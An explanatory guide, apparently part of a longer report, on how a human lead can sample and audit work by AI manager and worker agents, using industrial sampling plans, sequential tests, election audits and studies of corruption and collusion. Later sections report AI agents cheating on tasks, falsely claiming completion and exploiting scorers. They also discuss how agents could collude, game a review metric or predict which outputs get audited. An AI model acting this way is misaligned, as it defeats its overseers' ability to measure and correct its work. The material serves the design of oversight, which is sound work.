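Skip-lot sampling saves more work by leaving some batches uninspected. In the common version, SkSP-2, the inspector tests every batch until *i* in a row pass, then tests each later batch with probability *f*, and returns to testing every batch after a failure. This is CSP-1 applied to whole batches. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) reports that the new edition adds skip-lot sampling to the switching rules, and that "supplier" in those rules can mean a part of the same organisation. A lead with three AI managers might skip reviewing the most reliable manager three weeks out of four and do those reviews on the other two instead.

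The choice of batches has to be unpredictable. US rules for food containers, shown in CustomsMobile's *Flow diagram for skip lot sampling and inspection*, require inspectors who check half or a quarter of the batches to pick them at random rather than take every second or fourth one.

Whether skipping is safe depends on how well past batches predict the next one. Boarnet and Powell (2025), in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, simulated ammunition testing under several patterns of quality. With six passes required before skipping and one batch in ten tested afterwards, SkSP-2 produced these results:

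| Pattern of quality | Reduction in testing | Bad batches accepted when testing every batch | Bad batches accepted with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and good | 87% | None existed | None existed |
| Gradual drift with some noise | 37% | 16% | 20% |
| Erratic, with no trend | 70% | 30% | 80% |

When quality was erratic, a run of passes was a poor guide to the next batch, so the inspector kept skipping bad ones. Boarnet and Powell's own method, which gives recent results more weight and adjusts the chance of testing accordingly, also failed on the erratic pattern. It accepted between 71% and 85% of the bad batches, depending on its risk setting. AI research could easily resemble this pattern, since one new script or dataset can spoil a week's work without warning. Skipping a manager for a week is therefore hard to justify until the lead has seen that the manager's defect rate stays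 fairly steady.

### Wald's sequential test

The plans described so far fix the sample size for each decision. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that a reviewer can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The reviewer first chooses an acceptable defect rate and an unacceptable one. After each review, the reviewer divides the probability of the result under the unacceptable rate by its probability under the acceptable rate, then multiplies this ratio by the ratios from earlier reviews.

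Suppose the lead would be content with a defect rate of 2% and alarmed by one of 8%. A defect is four times as likely at 8% as at 2%, so each defect multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4. A sound output is slightly less likely (92% against 98%), so each one multiplies the ratio by 0.939. Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing* gives the stopping limits. If α is the risk of rejecting good work and β is the risk of accepting bad work, the lead accepts when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) and rejects when it rises to (1 − β)/α. With both risks at 10%, the limits are 1/9 and 9.

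| Defects found so far | Accept after this many reviews | Reject if the latest defect came within the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | – |
| 1 | 58 | – |
| 2 | 81 | 11 reviews |
| 3 | 104 | 34 reviews |

Thirty-five sound outputs in a row are enough for the test to accept, and two defects within the first 11 reviews are enough for it to reject. The test takes an average of about 56 reviews if the true defect rate is 2% and about 42 if it is 8%, while a fixed plan with the same risks needs 82. The saving is smallest at rates between 2% and 8%. At the example week's 4% rate, the test averages just under 70 reviews and accepts a little more than 60% of the time.

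Stopping early is valid here because the limits allow for it. A lead who planned 82 reviews but stopped as soon as the results looked good would accept bad work more often than intended. The test also has to allow for defects the lead misses. If the lead catches 60% of defects, defect rates of 2% and 8% look like 1.2% and 4.8%, and acceptance takes 60 clean reviews instead of 35.

BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* warns that such plans assume defects occur independently. If both early defects came from one faulty script, they are stronger evidence of a problem with the script than with the manager's work in general.

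Wald's test stops once it accepts or rejects a manager, but a lead also needs to notice when a good manager gets worse. A running score called a CUSUM can detect this with the same arithmetic. The score starts at zero, rises 22 points for each defect and falls one point for each sound output, but never drops below zero. If the lead investigates when it reaches 35, the alarm comes after an average of about 33 reviews at an 8% defect rate and about 300 at 2%. The lead would then get a false alarm about once in ten weeks and catch a real decline in just over a week. Hryniewicz favours rules of this kind over CSP-1 for future standards because they react quickly to a change without raising an alarm at every isolated defect.

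### Election audits

Election officials use sequential tests to check machine counts of votes. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains that in a risk-limiting audit, people examine some of the paper ballots to check whether the machines found the real winners. If the sample doesn't provide strong enough evidence that they did, people count every ballot, and their count replaces the machines'. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. *Auditing Elections* notes that with a limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count.

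In a simple audit of a two-candidate election, auditors draw ballots at random and keep a running product. If the winner's reported share is 60%, each ballot for the winner multiplies the product by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.8. The auditors can stop when the product reaches 20. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the reported share is right, reaching 20 takes about 150 ballots on average. With a reported share of 52%, it takes about 3,800.

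A lead could check an AI grader in the same way. Suppose a grader compares 10,000 pairs of answers and picks the new training method's answer in 60% of them. The lead judges randomly drawn pairs without seeing the grader's choices, and needs about 150 to confirm which method is better. Each judgement might take a few minutes, so the lead would finish the audit within a week.

The audit confirms the winner but not the 60% figure. It assumes that the human judgement of each pair is correct, just as an election audit assumes that the paper record is trustworthy. If the product never reaches 20, the comparison remains unconfirmed, because the lead can't judge all 10,000 pairs. Wald's test, by contrast, requires strong evidence to reject work as well as to accept it. The election rule is the better model for a conclusion that the team will rely on heavily, because running out of time never counts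 as approval.

### What one defect should set off

In most weeks like the example week, 30 random reviews turn up at least one defect. If every defect stopped the manager, the team would spend much of its time waiting. The lead should trace the cause of every defect, but should change the overall review rate only when the running score or a switching rule requires it.

#### Searching related outputs

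When factory inspectors find a defective item, they check others produced near it. Under CSP-5, a variant of Dodge's plan, they check the whole segment of production from which the defective item was drawn. At a sampling rate of 1/50, that would be 50 outputs. For a critical defect, *MIL-STD-1916* requires inspection of everything produced since the last sound unit. Research outputs finished on the same afternoon may have nothing in common, so a lead who finds an error should instead look for outputs that could be affected by the same cause.

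After finding a defective output, the lead can use the correlation between outputs to decide which to check next. If verdicts on two outputs correlate at ρ, finding one defective raises the chance that the other is defective from *p* to p + ρ(1 − p). With ρ at 0.3, as in the earlier example of outputs from one run, the chance rises from 4% to 33%. If outputs that share only an AI manager correlate at 0.01, it rises from 4% to 5%. The lead would therefore start with outputs that use the same code or data, then check the same worker agent's other work, and leave the manager's remaining approvals to the random sample.

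Agents don't have to rerun every experiment that shares a faulty script. After the defect in the mathematics experiment, they could first count the cut-off answers in the saved results. They then need to retest only the experiments in which the compared models reached the 512-token limit at different rates. The lead then checks a few outputs that the agents cleared and a few that they flagged. Defects found in this search don't count toward the random-sample estimate or the running score, because the lead went looking for them.

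#### Suspending conclusions

While the search continues, the lead suspends every conclusion that depends on the defective output. This includes conclusions from later experiments that built on its result, even if their own code is sound. A team that chose its training data because the worked solutions seemed to improve reasoning would have to reconsider that choice. Some conclusions will survive, and the lead can restore each one when a corrected run supports it or someone shows that it would hold without the defective result.

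#### Correcting the manager's instructions

After the mathematics experiment, the manager needs a new instruction to check whether any shared setting affects the compared models differently. An instruction to look for 512-token limits would be too narrow, because the next fault might be a time limit.

The lead should test the new instruction before relying on it. To do this, the manager reviews the original defective output again, along with altered copies that contain similar faults and some sound outputs that it approved before. The instruction is too narrow if the manager catches only the original, and too broad if it starts rejecting sound work. A manager that passes can then re-review its old approvals, which takes little human time and may reveal other defects of the same kind.

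### Resetting after a model change

A good record is evidence about the process that produced it. *MIL-STD-1916* requires full inspection to restart when production stops for more than three operating days, or when the units no longer share one configuration and stable conditions. Replacing the model behind a worker agent or an AI manager calls for similar caution, even when the new model is better on average, because it may make different mistakes.

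Suppose the lead has reviewed 300 outputs under the old model and found 6 defective, or 2%. The first 30 outputs under the new model include 3 defective ones. Pooling everything gives 9 defects in 330 reviews, or 2.7%, which looks like no change. The defect rate for the new outputs alone is 10%. Thirty reviews are too few to be sure of that figure, but the pooled figure mostly describes a model the team no longer uses.

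Between these extremes, the lead can keep the old record but reduce its weight. Counting each old review as a tenth of a new one gives 3.6 defects in 60 reviews, or 6%. The lead has to judge what fraction to use, and should do so before seeing the new results. Boarnet and Powell multiply the weight of old evidence by 0.8 with each batch. At 30 reviews a week, all the lead's past reviews together would then never count for more than 150 new ones. That works well for slow drift, but a new model is an abrupt change and calls for a single, much larger discount.

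Replacing models frequently can rule out light review. ISO's reduced level requires 15 passes in a row, which takes at least 15 weeks with weekly batches, so a team that changes its models every two months would never reach it.

The lead can quickly recover some information by having the new AI manager review stored outputs whose defects are already known. This takes almost no human time and shows whether the catch rate has fallen. The stored set should include defects the old manager caught as well as those it missed. If it contained only the misses, any replacement would look at least as good as the old manager, which caught none of them. Stored outputs can't show how often the new worker agents make mistakes, so the lead still has to review fresh work.

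Changing one thing at a time makes the results easier to interpret. If the team replaces the workers' model and the manager's in the same week, and the share of rejected outputs falls from 10% to 5%, the lead can't tell whether the work improved or the new manager is more lenient. Having the old manager review the same outputs for a week would help separate the two. Smaller changes, such as a new evaluation script or rewritten instructions, call for a reset only for the outputs they affect. The team should log the exact model version with each output, because a supplier may update a model without changing its name.

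### Trust earned on easy work

A lead who is short of time may argue that a manager with an excellent record on routine work deserves lighter review on harder work. This argument has some force, because hundreds of sound approvals make it unlikely that the manager approves everything without reading it or that the team's logs are generally unreliable. Either fault would affect harder work as well as routine work.

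The defect rate itself doesn't carry over to harder tasks, because worker agents make more mistakes on them and the manager recognises a smaller share of those mistakes. Suppose that 3% of routine data-cleaning outputs are defective and the manager misses 20% of those. On a new kind of training experiment, 30% are defective and the manager misses half. If the manager also rejects 2% of sound work in both cases, the defect rate among approved outputs is 0.6% for data cleaning and 18% for the experiments. The workers' defect rate is ten times as high and the miss rate two and a half times as high, but the rate among approved outputs is almost 30 times as high. A lead could find no defects in 300 reviews of approved data-cleaning work even if 18% of the approved experiments were defective.

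These rates are invented, and we lack direct evidence on how well an AI manager's record in one kind of research predicts its record in another. Gulati and Wunder's error-detecting probe became less accurate when they moved it to a different set of mathematics problems, which suggests that transfer is unreliable even between similar tasks. Industrial practice is also cautious. DLA Troop Support, which buys food for the US armed forces, does not allow skip-lot inspection for examinations of flexible pouches that cover critical defects.

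The argument can look better than it is because the lead misses some defects, and harder work is also harder for people to review. If the lead catches only 40% of defects in the new experiments, the true defect rate of 18% will appear to be about 7%.

A lead should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of work and start a harder kind at a high review rate. Ten sound outputs in a row, the number used for CSP-1 above, are too few to justify lighter review. The upper limit on the defect rate is still 26% after ten, and work that is 20% defective would pass such a test about one time in nine. The 35 clean reviews in Wald's test are a better minimum, and at two hours each they take 70 hours.

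## How managers and agents respond to being checked

The calculations so far assume that review measures the defect rate without changing it. But people who expect to be checked often work differently, and not always better. Economists and management researchers have studied this in companies, hospitals and governments. How far their findings apply to AI managers and worker agents depends on why people changed their behaviour.

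### Managers who fear losing their jobs

Letting staff bypass their manager can harm a company if it threatens the manager's job. Friebel and Raith (2004), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, argue that managers who could lose their jobs to better subordinates have a reason to recruit weak ones. A company can remove that reason by requiring staff to communicate only through their manager.

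In the model, an owner hires a manager without knowing how able the manager is, and the manager then decides how hard to look for a good worker. The manager and worker carry out a project, which succeeds or fails. A worker who is more able than the manager tries to prove it to the owner, and the message is more likely to reach the owner in a more open company. If it does, the owner dismisses the manager and promotes the worker. Otherwise, the owner keeps the manager if the project succeeded and hires a new one if it failed.

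Suppose a weak manager's project succeeds 60% of the time with a strong worker and 30% of the time with a weak one. The manager's chance of keeping the job is then:

| Chance that the worker's message gets through | With a strong worker | With a weak worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% |

In a company where workers cannot communicate directly with senior management, even a weak manager wants a strong worker. Once a worker's message to senior management has more than a 50% chance of getting through, a weak manager is safer with a weak worker. Good managers don't have this worry, because their workers cannot show that they are more able than their managers.

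Friebel and Raith prove that a closed company earns more than a fully open one if the owner has no control over the manager's hiring, openness has no other benefits, and future profits count for no more than present ones. A partly open company may do better than either. Compensating managers who lose their jobs after a successful project also helps, and if the compensation fully replaces their lost pay, openness no longer affects whom they hire.

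Support for the theory is indirect. Friebel and Raith cite a survey in which only 9% of 305 firms had subordinates appraise their managers. They also cite management writers who warn that bypassed managers may retaliate. Firms could avoid such appraisals for other reasons, such as the time they take.

### Supervisors who cover for workers

The opposite danger is that the manager and the worker become too friendly. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) describes an engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and reports the number of faulty ones to the top of the firm. An engineer with a fixed salary and no dealings with the worker has no reason to lie, so the firm can base the worker's pay on the reports.

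But the worker gains from a favourable report and can offer the engineer something in return. Tirole notes that this is rarely money, which would be too easy to discover. For instance, workers can refrain from strikes and complaints, which gives a foreman who defends them a quieter workshop. In the extreme case, where the firm has no other evidence of quality, the engineer's reports become worthless and the firm would do better without an engineer. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add that the worker may pay the supervisor in advance not to check.

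Favours are easier to exchange in a long relationship, because each side can punish the other for breaking the bargain. Tirole therefore expects organisations to move supervisors around and to hire outsiders such as consultants. The people at the top of the firm also have a strong incentive to "leapfrog" the supervisor and check the work directly, as a lead does in skip-level review.

### Senior managers on hospital wards

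Direct contact with front-line work can also backfire when nobody acts on what it reveals. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested a programme in which hospital executives watched staff at work, held meetings about safety and decided with local managers which problems to fix. They selected 92 American hospitals at random, then drew 24 of these to run the programme for 18 months, and 20 completed it.

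Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in participating areas, while it stayed at 3.8 in similar areas of the control hospitals. After adjusting for hospital size, starting scores and other differences, Tucker and Singer estimated the programme's effect at −0.17 points.

Ratings fell most where staff raised problems and saw little result. In one emergency department, the manager spent an entire safety meeting having staff rank the problems. The department solved none of them, and its rating dropped from 4.4 to 3.0. At another hospital, a safety committee had to confirm each problem before anyone could work on it. The hospital's safety officer said that raising awareness without resolving problems became "a bone of contention". By contrast, one ward's nurses complained that the room where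 they prepared medicines was so small that only one of them could do so at a time. The executives agreed to move the work to a larger room, and the ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. Chance probably explains some of these changes, since the departments whose ratings fell furthest had mostly started with high scores.

Areas did better when more of the problems they solved were easy, and when executives took responsibility for more of the fixes. An area improved by about 0.18 points more if the share of its problems assigned to executives was 23 percentage points higher. (Tucker and Singer give 0.79, but their regression implies that 0.79 is the difference between assigning executives none of the problems and assigning them all.) Solving more of the highest-ranked problems made no detectable difference.

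The hospitals chose how to handle problems, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomised result. The analysis of easy problems also covers only 24 areas. The ratings are nurses' opinions, because the hospitals would not share their records of safety incidents.

### Audits in Indonesia and Brazil

Some of the best evidence that checks can improve behaviour comes from village road projects in Indonesia. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were about to build a road with public money. Normally each project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, a member of the research team told some randomly chosen villages that an audit was certain.

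To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. The research team also surveyed prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. In villages that expected an audit, 19.2% of the spending on roads was missing, about 30% less than the 27.7% in villages without the announcement. The difference for roads alone was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but the drop of about nine percentage points for roads, culverts and other small works combined was significant.

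The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the effect. Auditors visited some villages during construction and others only after it had finished, and Olken found no significant difference between the two groups.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain of an audit. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. Prosecutions were rare. The audits had more effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. Olken estimates that the share of money missing in those villages fell to about 6%.

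In villages that expected an audit, officials also gave more of the project jobs to family members, a kind of favouritism that the auditors did not examine. Olken calls this suggestive evidence that one form of corruption can replace another, though officials may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

Olken separately tested anonymous comment forms for villagers. The forms reduced missing spending only in villages where schools distributed all of them. Elsewhere, local leaders could direct the forms to their supporters. An AI manager that chooses which worker agents' outputs reach the lead could similarly control the evidence.

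Brazil's government chose municipalities by lottery and audited their use of federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, the sample was 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so most municipalities were audited only once. Avis and colleagues conclude from an economic model fitted to the data that the audits worked mainly by making officials more afraid of consequences other than losing an election.

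The 8% in Brazil is much smaller than the 30% in Indonesia, but the two studies measured different things. The Indonesian villages knew that their current project would be audited. The Brazilian estimate is the lasting effect of an earlier audit on officials who did not know whether they would be audited again.

### When a check deters

The Indonesian results fit a simple rule. Someone who weighs only the expected gains and losses will avoid a shortcut if:

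probability of a check × catch rate × penalty > gain from the shortcut

The catch rate is the chance that a reviewer who checks the work recognises the shortcut. In Olken's experiment the probability of an audit rose to 100%, but auditors could seldom prove theft and the penalties were usually mild, so stealing could still be profitable.

In the example week, the lead reviews 30 of the 900 approved outputs and catches 60% of the defects in those 30. A worker agent that takes a shortcut in one of the 900 therefore has a 2% chance of being caught (30/900 × 0.6). For the expected penalty to outweigh the gain from the shortcut, the penalty has to be more than 50 times the gain.

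| Approved outputs reviewed | Catch rate | Chance of catching a shortcut | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 900 | 60% | 2% | 50 |
| 30 of 900 | 100% | 3.3% | 30 |
| 90 of 900 | 60% | 6% | 17 |
| 900 of 900 | 60% | 60% | 1.7 |

Habitual shortcuts are easier to deter. If a worker takes a shortcut in each of 50 outputs, the lead has a 64% chance of catching at least one, so a single penalty needs to be only about 1.6 times the total gain from all 50 to deter the worker.

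Sampling doubtful outputs more heavily makes the deterrent uneven. If the lead splits the 30 reviews equally between the 700 approvals the manager is highly confident in and the 200 it is less confident in, the penalty has to be 78 times the gain for the first group and 22 times for the second. A worker that can write persuasively enough to win the manager's high confidence therefore faces a weaker deterrent. If the lead reviews none of the high-confidence outputs, no penalty is large enough to deter the worker.

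The rule covers only deliberate shortcuts. A worker that doesn't know its evaluation script is faulty hasn't chosen to take a shortcut, although it may check its work more thoroughly if it expects a review.

### What worker agents have to lose

Agents take shortcuts even without a salary, career or re-election to protect, because training and instructions can give them goals that shortcuts help them reach. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task 29% of the time.

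Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes shortcuts taken by AI research agents. Nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model with the help of a much weaker "teacher" model, and a server scored their ideas. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer every time and ignored the teacher, even though learning from the teacher was the point of the experiment. On a coding task, an agent ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

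A penalty can affect such an agent in three ways: by costing it the task, through its instructions, or through training.

The threat of losing a task deters an agent from taking a shortcut only if the agent is inclined to finish the task and knows about the risk when it chooses the shortcut. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory can't learn from having lost an earlier one, so the lead has to put the warning in its instructions, just as Olken's team had to tell the Indonesian villages about the audits before construction started.

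A team can test whether such a warning improves research. Suppose 20% of write-ups fail to mention some of the runs in the log, as happened in the mathematics experiment. Software can count these omissions. If half of the week's 1,000 outputs came from workers whose instructions mentioned random audits, the lead would have about an 85% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 13%. The 30 deep reviews alone would be too few to show such a difference.

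The lead should also check whether the workers did better research or only wrote more careful reports. Olken checked this in the villages and found signs that they spent more on their roads rather than just keeping better accounts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The deterrence rule applies almost literally in training, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to do whatever raises its average reward. If a shortcut adds 0.1 to the average reward and the lead catches it 2% of the time, the penalty for being caught has to exceed 5. A penalty that rare is hard to learn from. Most research teams also rent their models from a developer and can't retrain them for every finding, so they have to rely on the instructions they give the models and the tasks they assign them.

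### What changes with an AI manager

In Friebel and Raith's model, openness does harm because managers lose pay when they are dismissed. If they lost nothing, openness wouldn't affect hiring, and the owner would do best with a fully open company. An AI manager loses no pay, so the lead doesn't need to stay away from the manager's workers to protect the manager's standing.

A badly chosen score could recreate the problem. Suppose the team instructs or trains the AI manager only to minimise escaped defects. In the example week, the manager could reject all 200 of its lower-confidence approvals. Escaped defects would fall from 36 to 7, but the team would lose 171 sound outputs. Like the Indonesian officials who hired relatives, the manager would do well on what the auditor examines at the expense of something else. By sampling rejected outputs too, the lead can find wrongly rejected work and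 count it against the manager.

If the team scores both the AI manager and its workers on the number of approved outputs, both benefit from lenient review, even without the exchange of favours in Tirole's bargain between supervisor and worker. The remedy is to score the manager on whether its verdicts agree with the lead's. Bargains that depend on repaying favours should be harder for agents that remember nothing between tasks, but shared notes or a long common conversation could serve as a memory. Pairing managers with different workers each week is an easy precaution.

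The lesson from the hospitals only partly applies here. Worker agents probably won't become discouraged if the lead ignored last month's findings, though the engineers who run the team might. But collecting findings without fixing their causes is as useless in research as in a hospital. Each confirmed defect needs someone with the authority to get it fixed, and quick repairs shouldn't wait for a committee to rank the whole list.

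Bypassing a manager can also create conflicting orders, even if the manager can't take offense. Suppose the lead asks one worker why it stops answers at 512 tokens. The worker might treat the question as an instruction and raise the limit to 2,048, while the AI manager keeps the other workers at 512. The workers' results would no longer be comparable, and the manager might not know why. The lead can avoid this by questioning a copy of the worker that can't change any files, and by sending all changes through the manager. In an emergency the lead may have to stop a worker directly, but should record the order where the manager will read it.

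### Audit results as training data

A developer that trains its own research agents may want to use the lead's verdicts as a reward. The agents would then learn to avoid the defects the lead catches, but those the lead misses would remain, as with any training on human approval.

For example, suppose the agents produce equal numbers of data leaks and mistaken interpretations, and the lead catches 80% of the leaks but only 20% of the mistaken interpretations. If training removes each kind of defect in proportion to how often the lead catches it, the results would be:

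| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | 50 | 10 |
| Mistaken interpretations | 50 | 40 |
| All defects | 100 | 50 |
| Defects the lead would catch by reviewing everything | 50 | 16 |
| Lead's catch rate | 50% | 32% |

Training has halved the number of defects, but the number that the lead would find has fallen by 68%. A lead who still assumed a 50% catch rate would estimate that 32 defects remain, when the actual number is 50. The agents in this example haven't set out to deceive anyone. If training also taught them to make leaks harder to recognise, the estimate would be further off.

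Some audits therefore have to stay out of training. It is convenient to train on defects from the targeted sample, which contains more of them, and keep the random sample for measurement. Agents shouldn't be able to read the records of the random audits, or the verdicts could reach them through the team's shared notes.

Keeping the verdicts separate isn't enough if the same lead does both kinds of review in the same way, because agents that have learned to satisfy that lead will also do so in the random sample. Some of the audits kept out of training should use a different reviewer or a different method, such as repeating an experiment with new data. Planting new defects would show whether the lead's catch rate has changed, but only for the kinds of defect that someone thought to plant.

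Results from the nine Claude agents show why it matters to test agents' methods outside the task they worked on. On the chat task whose score they were trying to raise, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher and the best performance possible for the strong model. When Anthropic tried their best method on unfamiliar tasks, it closed 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding. Their second-best method made coding performance worse. The best method also produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using the company's own training system. These agents adapted to a score during a project rather than in training, but the same precaution applies.

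Bowkis and colleagues consider human approval inadequate for training agents on tasks that people judge badly. The two alternatives they see are to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skills to transfer, or to improve the judgements, for instance by breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check. Neither is a solved problem. A developer can still favour verdicts that rest on more than the lead's opinion. In the mathematics experiment, most of the gain disappeared in the retest with a longer token limit, so the retest result would be a safer reward than a reviewer's impression of the write-up.

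### Why the selection must be unpredictable

Deterrence depends on how likely a worker thinks a check is when deciding whether to take a shortcut. If the worker can predict which 30 of 900 outputs the lead will review, the perceived chance is zero for the other 870. A lead who reviews only gains of more than five points gives workers a reason to report 4.9. Leads can continue targeted review, but every other output also needs some chance of selection.

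The lead should announce that random reviews take place, but not which outputs they will cover. The lead should draw the sample after the worker has submitted its output and the AI manager has given its verdict. If the manager knew the selection earlier, it could check those 30 outputs more carefully than the rest. The lead would then underestimate the defect rate, and the reviews would no longer deter careless checking of the other outputs.

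Agents may work out which outputs have been selected for review from details that a human employee would not notice. Software usually draws a sample with a pseudorandom generator, which always gives the same list from the same seed, so an agent that can read the program and the seed can reproduce the list. The lead should generate the seed outside the agents' environment, after the outputs are final. Reviewing copies of the files also helps, because requests to open the originals could reveal which outputs the lead has chosen.

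Rules that change the review rate can give agents a similar clue. Under CSP-1, a worker could take care while the lead checks everything and take shortcuts once sampling resumes. The lead can't hide full checking if the manager's approvals stop during it, but can keep the review rate high for a random period after approvals restart.

The lead should also vary what each review examines, within the two-hour limit. The auditors in Indonesia checked accounts and construction but not who got the jobs, and favouritism in hiring increased. A lead who always compares the code with the write-up but never reads the raw answers leaves a similar gap. Choosing one extra check at random for each output, such as reading 20 more answers or rerunning a discarded model, gives every part of the work some chance of being inspected.

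## When sampling is enough and when everything must be checked

A lead who reviews 30 of the 900 approved outputs leaves 870 unexamined, however unpredictable the selection. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm from a missed defect compares with the effort of a review. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, worked out a simple case in *Out of the Crisis* and concluded that a factory with a stable defect rate should check either every item or none.

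### Deming's all-or-none rule

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the rule for a factory that buys parts. Suppose a share *p* of the parts is defective, checking a part costs k₁, and a defective part costs k₂ to put right once it is inside a finished product. Checking a part then costs k₁ and saves *p* × k₂ on average. The balance is the same for every part, so if one check is worth making, all of them are:

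check everything if p > k₁ / k₂; otherwise check nothing

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set that contained a bad one, so testing every circuit saved money only if more than 1% were defective. Only 0.015% were, and the company wasted almost $18 on every 60 circuits by testing them all. In a department store, a check cost $0.25 and a mistake that reached a later department cost $500, so the threshold was 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so checking every one was cheaper.

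In the example week, a review takes two hours. If an escaped defect makes people waste or repeat 100 hours of work, the threshold is 2/100, or 2%. A review prevents that loss only if the reviewer notices the defect, so with a catch rate *c* the threshold becomes k₁ / (c × k₂). For a lead who catches 60% of defects, it is 3.3%.

| Cost of an escaped defect | Threshold if reviews catch every defect | If they catch 60% | If they catch 5% |
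|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 20% | 33% | Never worth reviewing |
| 100 hours | 2% | 3.3% | 40% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.2% | 0.33% | 4% |
| 20,000 hours | 0.01% | 0.017% | 0.2% |

The cost of an escaped defect is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it depends on whose time the defect wastes. At the rates in Chen and colleagues' study, 100 hours of an agent's work cost about as much as 2.7 hours of a person's. If an escaped defect wasted only agents' time, the threshold would be about 74%.

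Deming's rule also assumes that the factory tests the finished product and that a defective part always makes the product fail that test. Research often has no such test, so the cost of a missed defect has to include the harm from defects that nobody ever finds.

### When full review takes more time than the lead has

The 4% defect rate in the example week is above both the 2% and 3.3% thresholds. Reviewing all 900 approved outputs would take 1,800 hours, and a lead who caught 60% of the 36 defects would save about 2,160 hours of later work. Full review would therefore save more time than it takes, but the lead has only 60 hours.

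Automatic checks are usually the response that takes the least of the lead's time, because they can run on every output and need the lead only when they flag something. Suppose a set of them, including the warning about cut-off answers from the mathematics experiment, catches 12 of the 36 defects and wrongly flags 9 sound outputs. If each flag takes an hour to settle, the lead spends 21 hours and saves 1,200 hours. The defect rate among the remaining outputs falls to 2.7%, below the 3.3% needed to make full review by this lead worthwhile.

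A better AI manager could have the same effect. The defect rate among approved outputs would fall to 3.3% if the manager's miss rate fell from 30% to about 25%, and to 2% if it fell to about 15%. Deming preferred such improvements to inspection. Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts* quotes the warning that "dependence on inspection is hazardous and costly", although Deming accepted that extreme situations, such as threats to safety, may require checking everything.

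The team could also produce less, but it would have to cut production from 1,000 outputs a week to about 33 for the lead to review every approved output. A milder option is to keep most outputs provisional and require a review of each one only before someone relies on it.

Applying Deming's rule to separate groups of outputs also reduces the work. Each review takes two hours. Of the 200 approvals in which the manager had lower confidence, 14.5% are defective, so reviewing one saves 8.7 hours on average. Only 1% of the 700 high-confidence approvals are defective, so reviewing one saves an average of 0.6 hours. Reviewing only the 200 would take 400 hours and prevent about 17 of the 22 escapes that full review would prevent. That would still require nearly seven people with 60 hours each.

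Otherwise the team accepts the losses. A lead who spends all 60 hours on lower-confidence approvals prevents 2.6 escapes on average, and the team loses about 3,300 hours to the other 33. A team that loses that much time every week has a strong case for hiring reviewers. If nobody can identify the lost hours, the estimate of 100 hours per escape is probably too high.

### When a sample is still worth taking

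Deming's rule assumes that the defect rate is known and never changes, so sampling has no value under it. When the rate is unknown, a sample can show whether it is above or below the threshold. SPC for Excel cautions that a factory that has stopped inspecting a supplier's parts should still check enough of them to know that the supplier's process remains stable.

For example, suppose a manager's defect rate is 1% in nine weeks out of ten and 10% in the tenth, because of a model update or a new script. The average is 1.9%. A lead who caught every defect would have a threshold of 2%, so they would check nothing if they looked only at the average. But in the bad week, 90 defects would escape and waste 9,000 hours, when 1,800 hours of review would have caught them.

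Suppose instead that the lead reviews 30 random outputs every week and calls in enough people to review the rest whenever at least two are defective. This rule triggers a full review in 82% of bad weeks and 4% of good ones. Over ten weeks, the samples take 600 hours and unnecessary full reviews waste about 300, but the plan saves about 5,900 hours in the bad week, for a net gain of about 5,000 hours. Most research teams could not call in that many reviewers, so they would need a response that takes fewer people, such as holding back the week's conclusions.

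Sampling is hardest to justify when the rate is clearly and steadily above the threshold, because the lead already knows that something has to change. Papadakis, who worked on manufacturing inspection methods, analysed several factory processes in 1985 and found that full inspection saved money where Deming's rule called for it. The aim was to improve each process until inspection could stop, but in several cases this did not happen over a long period and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. A research team that introduces full review as a temporary measure may also have to keep it indefinitely.

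### Rescreening cervical smears

Medical laboratories have compared a thorough check of a sample with a quick check of everything. In a cervical smear test, a laboratory worker searches a microscope slide for abnormal cells that could develop into cancer. Most slides are negative, and a mistaken negative may go unnoticed for years, so laboratories recheck some or all of the negatives.

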